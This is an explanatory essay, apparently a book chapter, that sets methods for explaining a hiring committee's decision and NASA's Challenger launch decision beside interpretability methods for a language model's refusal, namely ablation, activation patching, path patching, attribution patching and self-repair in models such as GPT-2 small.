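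Hypothetical histories go further from the record. People use what they know about an event to build a theory of the process behind it, then work out what else that process could have produced. War games are an elaborate way of doing this. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report written with funding from the US Department of Defense, notes that behavioural scientists also run experiments to create "artificial histories" that they can examine afterwards. A hypothetical history can be no better than the theory behind it, and one real event provides little evidence for testing that theory.

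March and colleagues judge all these methods by reliability and validity. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* (Rerup and Zbaracki, 2021) defines learning as reliable to the extent that people's understanding of what happened is public, stable and shared, and valid to the extent that it helps them understand, predict and control events. Learning would be reliable but not valid if the four members all came to agree that the applicant lacked experience, and kept telling that story for years, when the gap was what had turned them against her. The two aims can also conflict, because a settled story discourages people from looking for evidence against it, while constant new interpretations prevent a stable, shared understanding from forming.

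March and colleagues say the methods are not guaranteed to produce either agreement or valid knowledge. Rerup and Zbaracki, who studied what four actors learned from the 1994 sinking of the ferry *Estonia*, criticize earlier models for assuming that everyone wants valid knowledge and will share it. A committee that expects a lawsuit has an obvious interest in remembering that it discussed her experience.

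### Reasoning about what would have happened

Historians and political scientists have the same problem with wars and revolutions, and they have worked out stricter rules for handling it. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, James Fearon (1991) argues that anyone who names a cause in a single case is also making a claim about what would have happened without it. Researchers can support that claim with other real cases that lack the cause, or by reasoning about an imagined version of the same case. Fearon accepts imagined cases but wants researchers to state them openly and defend them with known facts and general principles.

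He also requires the supposed change to be "cotenable" with the facts that the rest of the argument relies on. The claim "Without the gap, they would have interviewed her" may not meet this requirement. If she had spent those two years in a job, she would have had two more years of experience and perhaps a higher salary in mind, and she might not have applied at all. Someone who removes the gap and keeps everything else the same may be describing a person who could not have existed.

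Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, list six standards for counterfactual arguments, one of which is to rewrite as little history as possible. In the applicant's case, a small rewrite would be to suppose that the committee worked from a summary sheet and that the typist left out her dates of employment. This changes only what the committee knew about her life. An engineer who fills in the gap in a CV and reruns a model makes a similarly small change, and can then see the result. The committee's investigator has to argue for what the result would have been, and two investigators can meet all six standards and still disagree.

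### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing uses evidence from inside a case to choose between explanations of it. The investigator writes down what each explanation implies about the steps that led to the outcome, then looks for traces of those steps in documents and testimony. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) classifies these tests by what passing or failing them would show. An explanation has to pass a hoop test to stay in consideration, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing does little to weaken it.

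Suppose an investigator has narrowed the refusal down to two explanations, the gap ($G$) and her short experience ($R$), and thinks they are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid R)}.$$

The gap can't have been the reason unless somebody on the committee knew about it, so checking whether anyone knew is a hoop test. The investigator finds the summary sheet and checks whether it gave the candidate's dates of employment. If it didn't, and the members saw nothing else, $P(E \mid G)$ is zero and the investigator can drop the gap as an explanation. If it did, the gap remains a possible explanation, but the sheet might well have included the dates even if the members cared only about experience. If the chance of that is 70%, the odds are 1 to 0.7, and the probability of $G$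 rises only from 50% to 59%.

Next, the investigator looks for a message a member sent during the meeting, such as "two years out of work, so no from me". People rarely write such things down, so suppose the chance of finding one is 20% if the gap was the reason and 1% if it wasn't. Finding one multiplies the odds of $G$ by 20, which raises its probability from 59% to about 97%. Finding none lowers the probability from 59% to about 54%.

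All of these percentages except the zero are the investigator's judgements. An engineer measures a logit difference, but nobody has measured how often committee members send incriminating messages. An investigator who replaced the 1% with 10% would consider this message much weaker evidence. The message also shows only one member's reason for their vote. If the other three had already decided against her for lack of experience, she would have failed with or without the gap. Process tracing is good at establishing which steps occurred, but showing that a step changed the outcome still requires a counterfactual argument.

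### The Challenger launch decision

NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 is one of the best-documented decisions an organization has made. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the two booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching because the forecast was below freezing and cold makes rubber stiff. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier launch.

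They made this case by telephone to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. The managers objected strongly. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty, during which one senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then came back on the line and recommended a launch. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

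The Rogers Commission, appointed by President Reagan, reported in June 1986 that the decision-making process was seriously flawed. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticized Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of passing them upwards. Many people took a simpler story from the investigation, that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives and bent the rules to do it.

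In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejects that story, though she began her research with something like it in mind. Engineers first found O-ring damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Later damage was sometimes worse, but each time they compared it with what they had already accepted, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. On her account, the managers on the telephone that night were following NASA's rules and applying standards that their engineers had helped to set. She agrees that schedule pressure mattered, but thinks it had shaped everyone's idea of normal work for years and did not make anyone break a rule that evening.

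Some evidence separates the two accounts. If managers were bending the rules, there should be rules they broke, so this is a hoop test for the simpler story. The strongest candidate for a broken rule was a formal launch constraint that NASA placed on the joint in 1985 and that a Marshall manager waived for six flights in a row. But Vaughan found that a waiver was an official procedure with its own paperwork, which NASA used when engineers judged that a part was safe to fly even though it did not meet a requirement. The reviews before earlier flights also support her account, since Thiokol's own engineers had recommended flying with the damage. Some documents fit her account less well. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that NASA could lose a flight, though he was asking for a team to work on the joint, not for a halt to launches.

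Vaughan has the stronger argument on the charge of rule-breaking. To make it, she had to read a great many documents, but she didn't need an experiment. Much of the other evidence doesn't help to choose between the accounts. The remark about the management hat, for example, is about as likely if the managers were gambling as if they sincerely thought the engineers had failed to prove their case.

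The Commission also found it "highly unlikely" that NASA would have launched that day if the decision-makers had known all the facts, a claim that no document can settle. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they would not have launched below 53°F if they had known about the recommendation. He probably meant it, but he said it after seven people had died, and knowing this may have influenced his judgment, just as Fischhoff's readers could not ignore the outcome of a war in Nepal. The claim also has a cotenability problem. Anyone who told the top officials about the engineers' objection would presumably also have told them that Thiokol had withdrawn it and recommended a launch. If Vaughan is right about the culture they shared, they might have accepted that recommendation. Nobody can rerun the evening with an extra telephone call to find out.

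The dispute over whether a chart could have stopped the launch has the same form. Thiokol's engineers had cited damage on one cold flight and one warm one, which made temperature look unimportant. The Commission later set out all the flights, including those without damage. The O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argues that a proper chart could have stopped the launch. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, reply that the engineers lacked the temperature data needed to draw it. If they are right, Tufte's counterfactual requires changing what happened in the months before the launch, not just on the evening before it.

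### When the records are enough

Still, good records can sometimes settle a single case without an experiment. The investigation into the physical cause of the *Challenger* disaster came close. Film showed puffs of dark smoke at a joint in the right-hand booster less than a second after ignition, and a flame near the same place about a minute later. Divers recovered pieces of that booster with a hole burned through them. The Commission ruled out the other possible causes, including the main engines and the fuel tank. Investigators didn't have to launch a second shuttle, but they did rely partly on tests of similar seals and joints in the cold, which they could run because one O-ring is much like another.

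Records of a committee's decision can replace a rerun if they include the rule that turned the members' opinions into a result. Suppose the company gives points for each part of an application and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. The applicant's score sheet shows 68, after a five-point deduction for the gap in her CV. Without the deduction, she would have scored 73 and got an interview. This answers her question about as firmly as an engineer could by editing the CV and running the model again.

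The subtraction assumes that the committee followed its rule and that the gap didn't also lower her other marks. A member who dislikes gaps may have given her three points for motivation instead of six without noticing why. The company can guard against this by having one person score her motivation without seeing her dates of employment, but it has to do so before anyone asks about the decision. Her own committee talked for ten minutes and wrote down only the result. A better investigation might still show that the members discussed the gap, but probably not that she would have got an interview without it.

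## Ablation and activation patching

An exact replay gives the engineers every activation behind the refusal, but they have to change an activation to find out what it did. Premise 3 is that they can change any part of the network while holding the rest as it was. Anyone who has the weights can overwrite an activation with a few lines of code, but choosing the new value is difficult.

### What to put in an activation's place

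Ablating a component means removing its contribution. But the later layers always read some value from the residual stream, so engineers have to replace the contribution with another value, and even setting it to zero is a substitution.

Suppose, for simplicity, that one attention head outputs a single number, 6 if the CV has a gap and 4 if it doesn't. Half of all CVs have a gap. The applicant's CV has one, so the head outputs 6. The engineers can replace that 6 in several ways, and each tests something different.

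| Method | What replaces the 6 | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the head adds nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean ablation | 5, the average over many CVs | What happens if the head's output is typical and carries nothing specific to this CV? |
| Resample ablation | 4 or 6, from another CV picked at random | What happens if the head responds to somebody else's CV? |
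| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage across many CVs | How well could the network do without any information from this head? |
| Activation patching | 4, from her own CV with the gap filled in | What difference does the gap make through this head? |

The result of zero ablation is hard to interpret because this head never outputs 0, and training has adjusted the later layers to numbers around 5. Setting the output to 0 removes the part common to all CVs along with the information about the gap, and losing the common part may do more harm. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation and suspected this was the reason. They switched to averages, which keep whatever is constant across inputs and remove what varies.

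In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the input that the later layers needed, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. If the engineers resample, the head may respond to a stranger's CV while all the other heads respond to the applicant's. The later layers might then treat the applicant as the stranger, or they might produce nonsense because the contradictory mixture is unlike anything in training. Either way, the measured damage is larger than it would be if only the head's information were lost.

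Optimal ablation is their attempt to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Let $f(X)$ be the model's normal output on input $X$, $f(X; c)$ its output when the component always has the value $c$, and $L$ a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The replacement is then

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_X\left[L\big(f(X; c),\, f(X)\big)\right].$$

No formula gives $c^*$ directly, so Li and Janson started from the average and adjusted it with an optimizer. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, using a task in which the model has to pick the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By definition, no other constant can do less damage on average, so the direction of the result was expected, but the size of the difference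 is surprising. If Li and Janson are right that all the excess is spoofing, about nine tenths of the damage measured in a typical zero ablation was caused by the inserted zero.

Optimal ablation can estimate how much a head matters for refusals in general, but not how much it mattered for the applicant's refusal, because the method needs a whole set of inputs. For her CV alone, the constant that does the least damage is 6, the value the head already had, so the measured effect is zero.

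### States that no input produces

The second half of the premise, "while holding the rest as it was", causes a separate problem, which Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers, and the states that natural inputs produce fill a disc of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first number from the first state and the second number from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Each number is ordinary, but no natural input produces the two together. Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps can produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three widely used intervention methods on real networks, and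 all three moved the internal states away from the natural ones.

An unnatural state is harmless if the next layer is unaffected by the direction in which the state has moved, since that layer's output stays exactly the same. It is dangerous when the change switches on something that is normally off. Grant and colleagues showed this with a tiny network that sorts inputs into A and B. It passes four numbers through three units, and a positive total means A. Natural A inputs turn on the first unit or the second, and no natural input turns on the third. The researchers took a B input and added the average difference between A states and B states, which is a common way to test whether that difference makes a network answer A. The total rose from 0 to 0.5 and the answer changed to A, but the whole increase came from the third unit. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a theory about how the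 network recognizes A, even though the change worked through a unit that plays no role in recognizing natural A inputs.

The same small network also shows that the average of two A states need not be an A state. Its two natural A states have totals of 0.25 and 0.5, but the state halfway between them has a total of 0.

In an extended version of the network, the same change to the B input is harmless in some contexts and changes the answer to a third class in others. Grant and colleagues say that checking every context is infeasible in practice. They recommend reporting how far altered states are from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts. They also adapted one intervention method to keep its altered states closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the distance without making the method less accurate, but they warn that a smaller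 distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. They have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

Premise 3 therefore correctly describes what engineers can do. They can set any activation to any value without changing the equations for the others. But what the network does in an impossible state may have little to do with how it processed the application. Fearon's requirement that a supposed change be cotenable with the remaining facts applies inside a network too.

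### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on a second, similar input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over ablation in most situations. Patching tends to keep the network closer to its natural states and lets the experimenter choose which information to change.

In the standard example, from Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the average logit difference in favour of the right name was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*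 (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because it requires the right name to score higher than every other possible next word, not just the other name.

A patching experiment on this sentence goes as follows:

1. Choose an altered input. Wang and colleagues put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence settles who gets the drink.
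2. Run the model on the altered input and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the original input, but overwrite one activation, such as one head's output at the final word, with the stored one.
4. Read the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" and compare it with the original 3.56.
5. Repeat this for every head, and average over many pairs of sentences.

If the difference falls from 3.56 to 1, the head carried something that the model needed in order to choose Mary over John.

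Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two inputs, so the choice of altered input determines what the experiment can find. If the engineers compare the applicant's CV with a copy in which they have filled the gap, they may find the heads that respond to gaps. They will not find the heads that process the job's requirements, because the requirements are the same in both runs, even if the refusal depended on those heads just as much. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes for exploring and a wide range of changes for checking a finished account.

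Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a measure of a patch's effect, because components add to the residual stream and each addition moves the logit difference by roughly a fixed amount. The change in probability depends on the starting point. If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, adding 2 to the logit difference in favor of "no" raises the chance of a "no" from 50% to 88% when the difference was zero, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it was already 4. Measured by probability, the same head would look important for one applicant and irrelevant for another. But the logit difference can rise because a patch lowered the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

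### The circuit for choosing a name

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues attribute most of its performance on the task to 26 of these heads, which they call a circuit and sort into seven groups.

The process starts at the second "John", where three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", meaning that they give it most of their weight. Their output marks the name as a repeat. Four induction heads add the same kind of signal less directly, using the output of two previous-token heads, which record at each word the word before it. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use these signals to reduce the attention that three name-mover heads give to "John". The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads instead lower the score of the name they attend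 to. The remaining eight are backup heads, which take over copying when researchers knock out the name movers.

Wang and colleagues tested these descriptions. To see whether the name movers really copy, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then used patching to separate two things the S-inhibition heads could be passing on, which name occurs twice and where it first occurred. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences with different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the repeated name and reversed only the information about position, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Position matters more than the name, which few people would have guessed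 from the model's answers.

They also ran the circuit alone, replacing every other head's output with its average, and it kept 87% of the original logit difference. Their account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have found this trick without knowing the circuit. The account also failed their hardest test. They searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, and found some for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The best-known circuit is therefore incomplete, even for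 one type of sentence in a small model.

### Two directions that give different answers

The procedure above puts an altered value into the original run, which researchers call noising. They can also go the other way and put an original value into the altered run, which they call denoising. Let $a$ be the original input, $a'$ the altered one and $M$ the component. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the logit difference when the model reads $a$ but the component has the value it would have had on $a'$. Noising measures

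$$\text{NIE} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')),$$

and denoising measures

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a')).$$

The letters stand for "natural indirect effect" and "pure indirect effect", but researchers use these names inconsistently. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use them this way but note that Pearl gave the name "natural indirect effect" to the quantity they call the pure one. Activation patching is also called "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation". Because the names vary, readers have to check which run received the foreign value to know what an experiment measured.

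The direction matters most when components depend on each other. Suppose two heads respond to the gap in the applicant's CV, and the score in favour of "no" can only be 3 or 0. Both heads are active in the original run, which includes the gap, and the score is 3. In the altered run, the gap is filled in, so both heads are inactive and the score is 0.

First, suppose either head alone is enough to cause a refusal. The engineers noise head 1 by making it inactive in the original run. Head 2 is still active, so the score stays at 3 and the effect is $3 - 3 = 0$. They get the same result when they noise only head 2, so they might conclude that neither head matters. Then they denoise head 1 by making it active in the altered run. The score rises from 0 to 3, so the effect is $3 - 0 = 3$.

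In another case, the refusal requires both heads. If the engineers make head 1 inactive in the original run, the score falls to 0, so noising gives 3. If they make head 1 active in the altered run, the score stays at 0 because head 2 is still inactive, so denoising gives 0.

| | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either head is enough | 0 | 3 |
| Both heads are needed | 3 | 0 |

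According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether the component was necessary to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The first case is an example of overdetermination, which is familiar in law. If two committee members each had a veto and both used it, each could truthfully say that the applicant would have been refused anyway.

Real heads give similar results, though less neatly. In tests by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising the name-mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while denoising it raised the difference by 2.58. It ranked twelfth among the 144 heads by noising and first by denoising. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads showed the opposite pattern. All of them ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. These heads detect a repeated name, and in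 a sentence without one, restoring a single head's output has almost no effect. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 across all heads, but 0.92 when the altered sentence only swapped the two names, because a smaller change leaves less room for interaction effects.

This is a problem for Premise 4, the claim that the measured difference shows what the part did in the original decision. Two engineers can both do the experiment correctly and report different contributions for the same head, one 0.29 and the other 2.58.

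Denoising also tends to overstate the importance of late components. A head near the end of the network receives the results of earlier layers, so copying its original output into the altered run can restore the whole answer even if twenty earlier heads did most of the computation.

### Following a single path

If patching one head lowers the refusal score, the engineers can't tell whether the head affected the score directly or through other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these two effects by letting the change reach only a chosen receiver.

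Path patching takes four runs. The first two store the activations for the original and the altered input. In the third, the model runs on the original input with every head frozen at its original output, except for the sender, which is set to its output from the altered input. The neuron blocks recompute as usual, and the researchers record the receiver's resulting input. In the fourth run, the model runs on the original input with nothing frozen, and the only change is that the receiver gets the recorded input. If the logit difference falls, the path from sender to receiver matters.

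Wang and colleagues used this to work backwards from the answer. They first took the final scores as the receiver and found the three name movers, plus two heads with the opposite effect. They then took as the receiver the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Next they looked for the heads that feed into those four. Each step narrowed the search, but the researchers still had to work out what each head was doing.

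*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths through a network. A researcher states which paths matter, patches all the others from a different input, and measures how much the output changes. If the researcher has identified the right paths, the output should barely change. The paper tested a popular account of how transformers complete a phrase that has already appeared in the text. The simplest version of that account, which involves only a few direct connections into the induction heads, explained only 28% of those heads' effect in a two-layer model.

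### A faster estimate and its errors

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. This is manageable for 144 heads, but large models have thousands of heads and far more neurons. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates the effects of all of them from a few runs. It uses the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each activation: how much the score would change if that activation moved by a tiny amount. If $m$ is the component's activation and $\delta$ is the change that patching would make, the true effect and the estimate are

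$$\Delta = Y(m + \delta) - Y(m), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_m Y \cdot \delta.$$

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the original and patched activations. Suppose the score is the square of the activation, and patching moves the activation from 1 to 2. The true effect is $4 - 1 = 3$. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 1 = 2$, which misses a third of the effect.

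Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. On the two-names task, it was 18% for GPT-2 small and 20% for the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, but on questions of fact it was 53% for Llama. Errors of this size can change which heads an engineer keeps. Head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the circuit, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the shortcut, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

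One might expect the error to come from the patched component's own nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang found that it comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds, and that a correction based on the component alone made the estimates far worse. Their correction adds a term for how the slope changes along the way:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_m Y \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

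where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In the example of the square, the extra term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$, and the corrected estimate is exactly 3. In real networks, the correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the other, it more than doubled the error, because the change was too large for one step. Splitting the change into five steps fixed that, and brought GPT-2 small's error on the two-names task down from 18% to 3%. It helped much less on questions of fact, where the Llama model's error only fell from 53% to 49%.

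A large extra term relative to the first estimate also signals that the estimate may be inaccurate. In a test on Pythia-410M, a smaller model, a cut-off of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, though only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large. For a single disputed refusal, it is probably sensible to screen with the shortcut, correct the doubtful estimates and then patch the most important components exactly. This procedure could still leave a head with a large effect off the shortlist for exact patching.

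### Patching a committee member

To do the same to the hiring committee, an investigator would need two hearings, the real one and another about the same CV with the gap filled in. The investigator pauses both at 3 p.m. and replaces what one member knows in the real hearing with what she knows in the second. Nothing else changes, so the other three members still know about the gap. The real hearing then continues, and the investigator sees whether the applicant gets an interview.

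Nobody can read out what a committee member knows at 3 p.m., let alone overwrite it. It also isn't clear what would have to be overwritten, since her knowledge of the gap in the applicant's CV is bound up with her impression of the applicant, her memory of reading the CV and whatever she was about to say. But suppose a future technology could overwrite that knowledge. The summary sheet in front of her would still show the gap, with "two years?" in her own handwriting in the margin, and a colleague would be halfway through answering a question about it that she no longer remembered asking. No CV could have put her in that state, and the committee might spend its remaining minutes finding out what was wrong with her. An engineer who patches an attention head risks a milder version of this problem, since the patched network may be in a state that no input could have produced.

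Path patching would be even stranger. To measure her direct influence on the chair, the investigator would have to let the chair hear her new remarks while the other two members repeated their original ones word for word, including replies to things she hadn't said this time.

The closest a company can come is to give one member a different summary sheet before the meeting. This changes what she reads at the start rather than directly changing what she knows at 3 p.m. By then, her questions or her silence about the gap have influenced the other three.

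## Self-repair after a part is removed

Suppose the engineers ablate one attention head in the model that refused the applicant, and the logit difference in favour of "no" falls from 2.0 to 1.9. According to Premise 4, that drop of 0.1 shows what the head did in the original decision. But the head may have added only 0.1 to the margin, or it may have added 1.0 and other components changed their output when it was removed, making up for 0.9 of the loss. An engineer who reads only the final score can't tell which happened, and might dismiss a head that supplied half the margin.

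### Causes that leave no gap

Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual theory of causation, along with its known problems. In this theory, a cause is roughly something without which the effect would not have happened.

Overdetermination occurs, for example, when two committee members both veto an applicant. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage, in which such causes contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. According to Mueller, experiments that remove one part at a time will systematically miss such causes.

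In preemption, only one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Say the first member to speak vetoes the application, and the chair, who would have vetoed it himself, moves on to the next file. Without the first member, the applicant would still have been refused, yet the chair's objection played no part in the refusal. A backup can also be active all along. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) has a diagram with one unit each for a general, a major and a private. The general's unit makes the private's unit fire, but the private's unit still fires if the general's is switched off, because the major's unit then has the same effect.

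The term "self-repair" names a measurement rather than a causal relation. After an ablation, the remaining components change, and this offsets part of the loss, much as colleagues take over the work of an employee who has died. The table compares cases in which two heads, A and B, together supply the whole logit difference of 2.0.

| | A adds | B adds | B adds once A is gone | Logit difference without A |
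| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overdetermination | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Preemption | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Partial self-repair | 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The answer is "no" in every row, so the engineers can't learn anything about A from the answer alone. They can see A's contribution in the logit difference in the overdetermined case, unless later layers cap the score. In the preempted case, the logit difference doesn't help either, and they have to look at what B did before and after A was removed.

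### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first observed self-repair in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between two names. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the circuit's three name mover heads, they labelled eight other heads as backups because each had an effect above 2%. They acknowledged that this cut-off was arbitrary, and only four of the eight behaved like name movers. The team warned that ablating part of a model changes the structure researchers then find in it.

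The neuron blocks in the same model were redundant too. When Wang and colleagues knocked out any single block after the first, the model still did well, but when they knocked out all of those later blocks together, it could no longer do the task. Anyone who tested those later blocks only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backups. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a general explanation.

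The researchers used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer, which they calculated by converting that output directly into scores. The total effect is how far the score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

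"The Hydra Effect" measured every layer's direct effect on the output, ablated one attention layer, and then measured them all again. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Across the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the network restored about 70% of the lost score.

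New heads accounted for only part of the repair. Some late neuron blocks had been lowering the top answer's score, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was removed. By layer 23 of 32, this change accounted for almost all of the response to the removal.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish self-repair from erasure. One part outputs $x$, a later part outputs $f$, and the result is $y = x + f$. In self-repair, $f$ is zero when $x$ has its normal value, and $f$ takes on that value when $x$ is removed. In erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always zero. Removing the first part leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but in erasure an engineer who concludes that the part made no difference to the result is right.

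### How much gets repaired

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and tested only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train Pythia-1B, a small open model. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and the ablation removes all of it, the score should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

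Many heads in the later layers of several families of models showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating an important head usually still had an effect. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for one head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head raised the score of the correct token. Because of this variation, the engineers can't use a head's usual rate of repair to correct the ablation result for one applicant.

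Some of the repair turned out to have nothing to do with backups. Even heads in Pythia's last layer, with no heads or neurons after them to compensate, showed it. The cause was normalization, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the scores. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation, then

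$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the applicant's score for "no" is 15, the score for "yes" is 13, and a head adds 0.5 to "no". Removing the head shrinks the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The score for "no" then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, which is a self-repair of 0.29, more than half of what the head added. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization contributes around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat that figure as a rough indication.

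Engineers who track the logit difference mostly avoid this problem, because the same division also raises the score for "yes", from 13 to 13.26. The difference falls from 2.0 to 1.53, a drop of 0.47, which is close to the full 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda also traced McGrath's erasure to individual neurons. If an early part adds $x$ and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the early part removes both, and the score falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final layer often repaired a tenth or more of a head's direct effect. But in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so there is no fixed set of repairing neurons.

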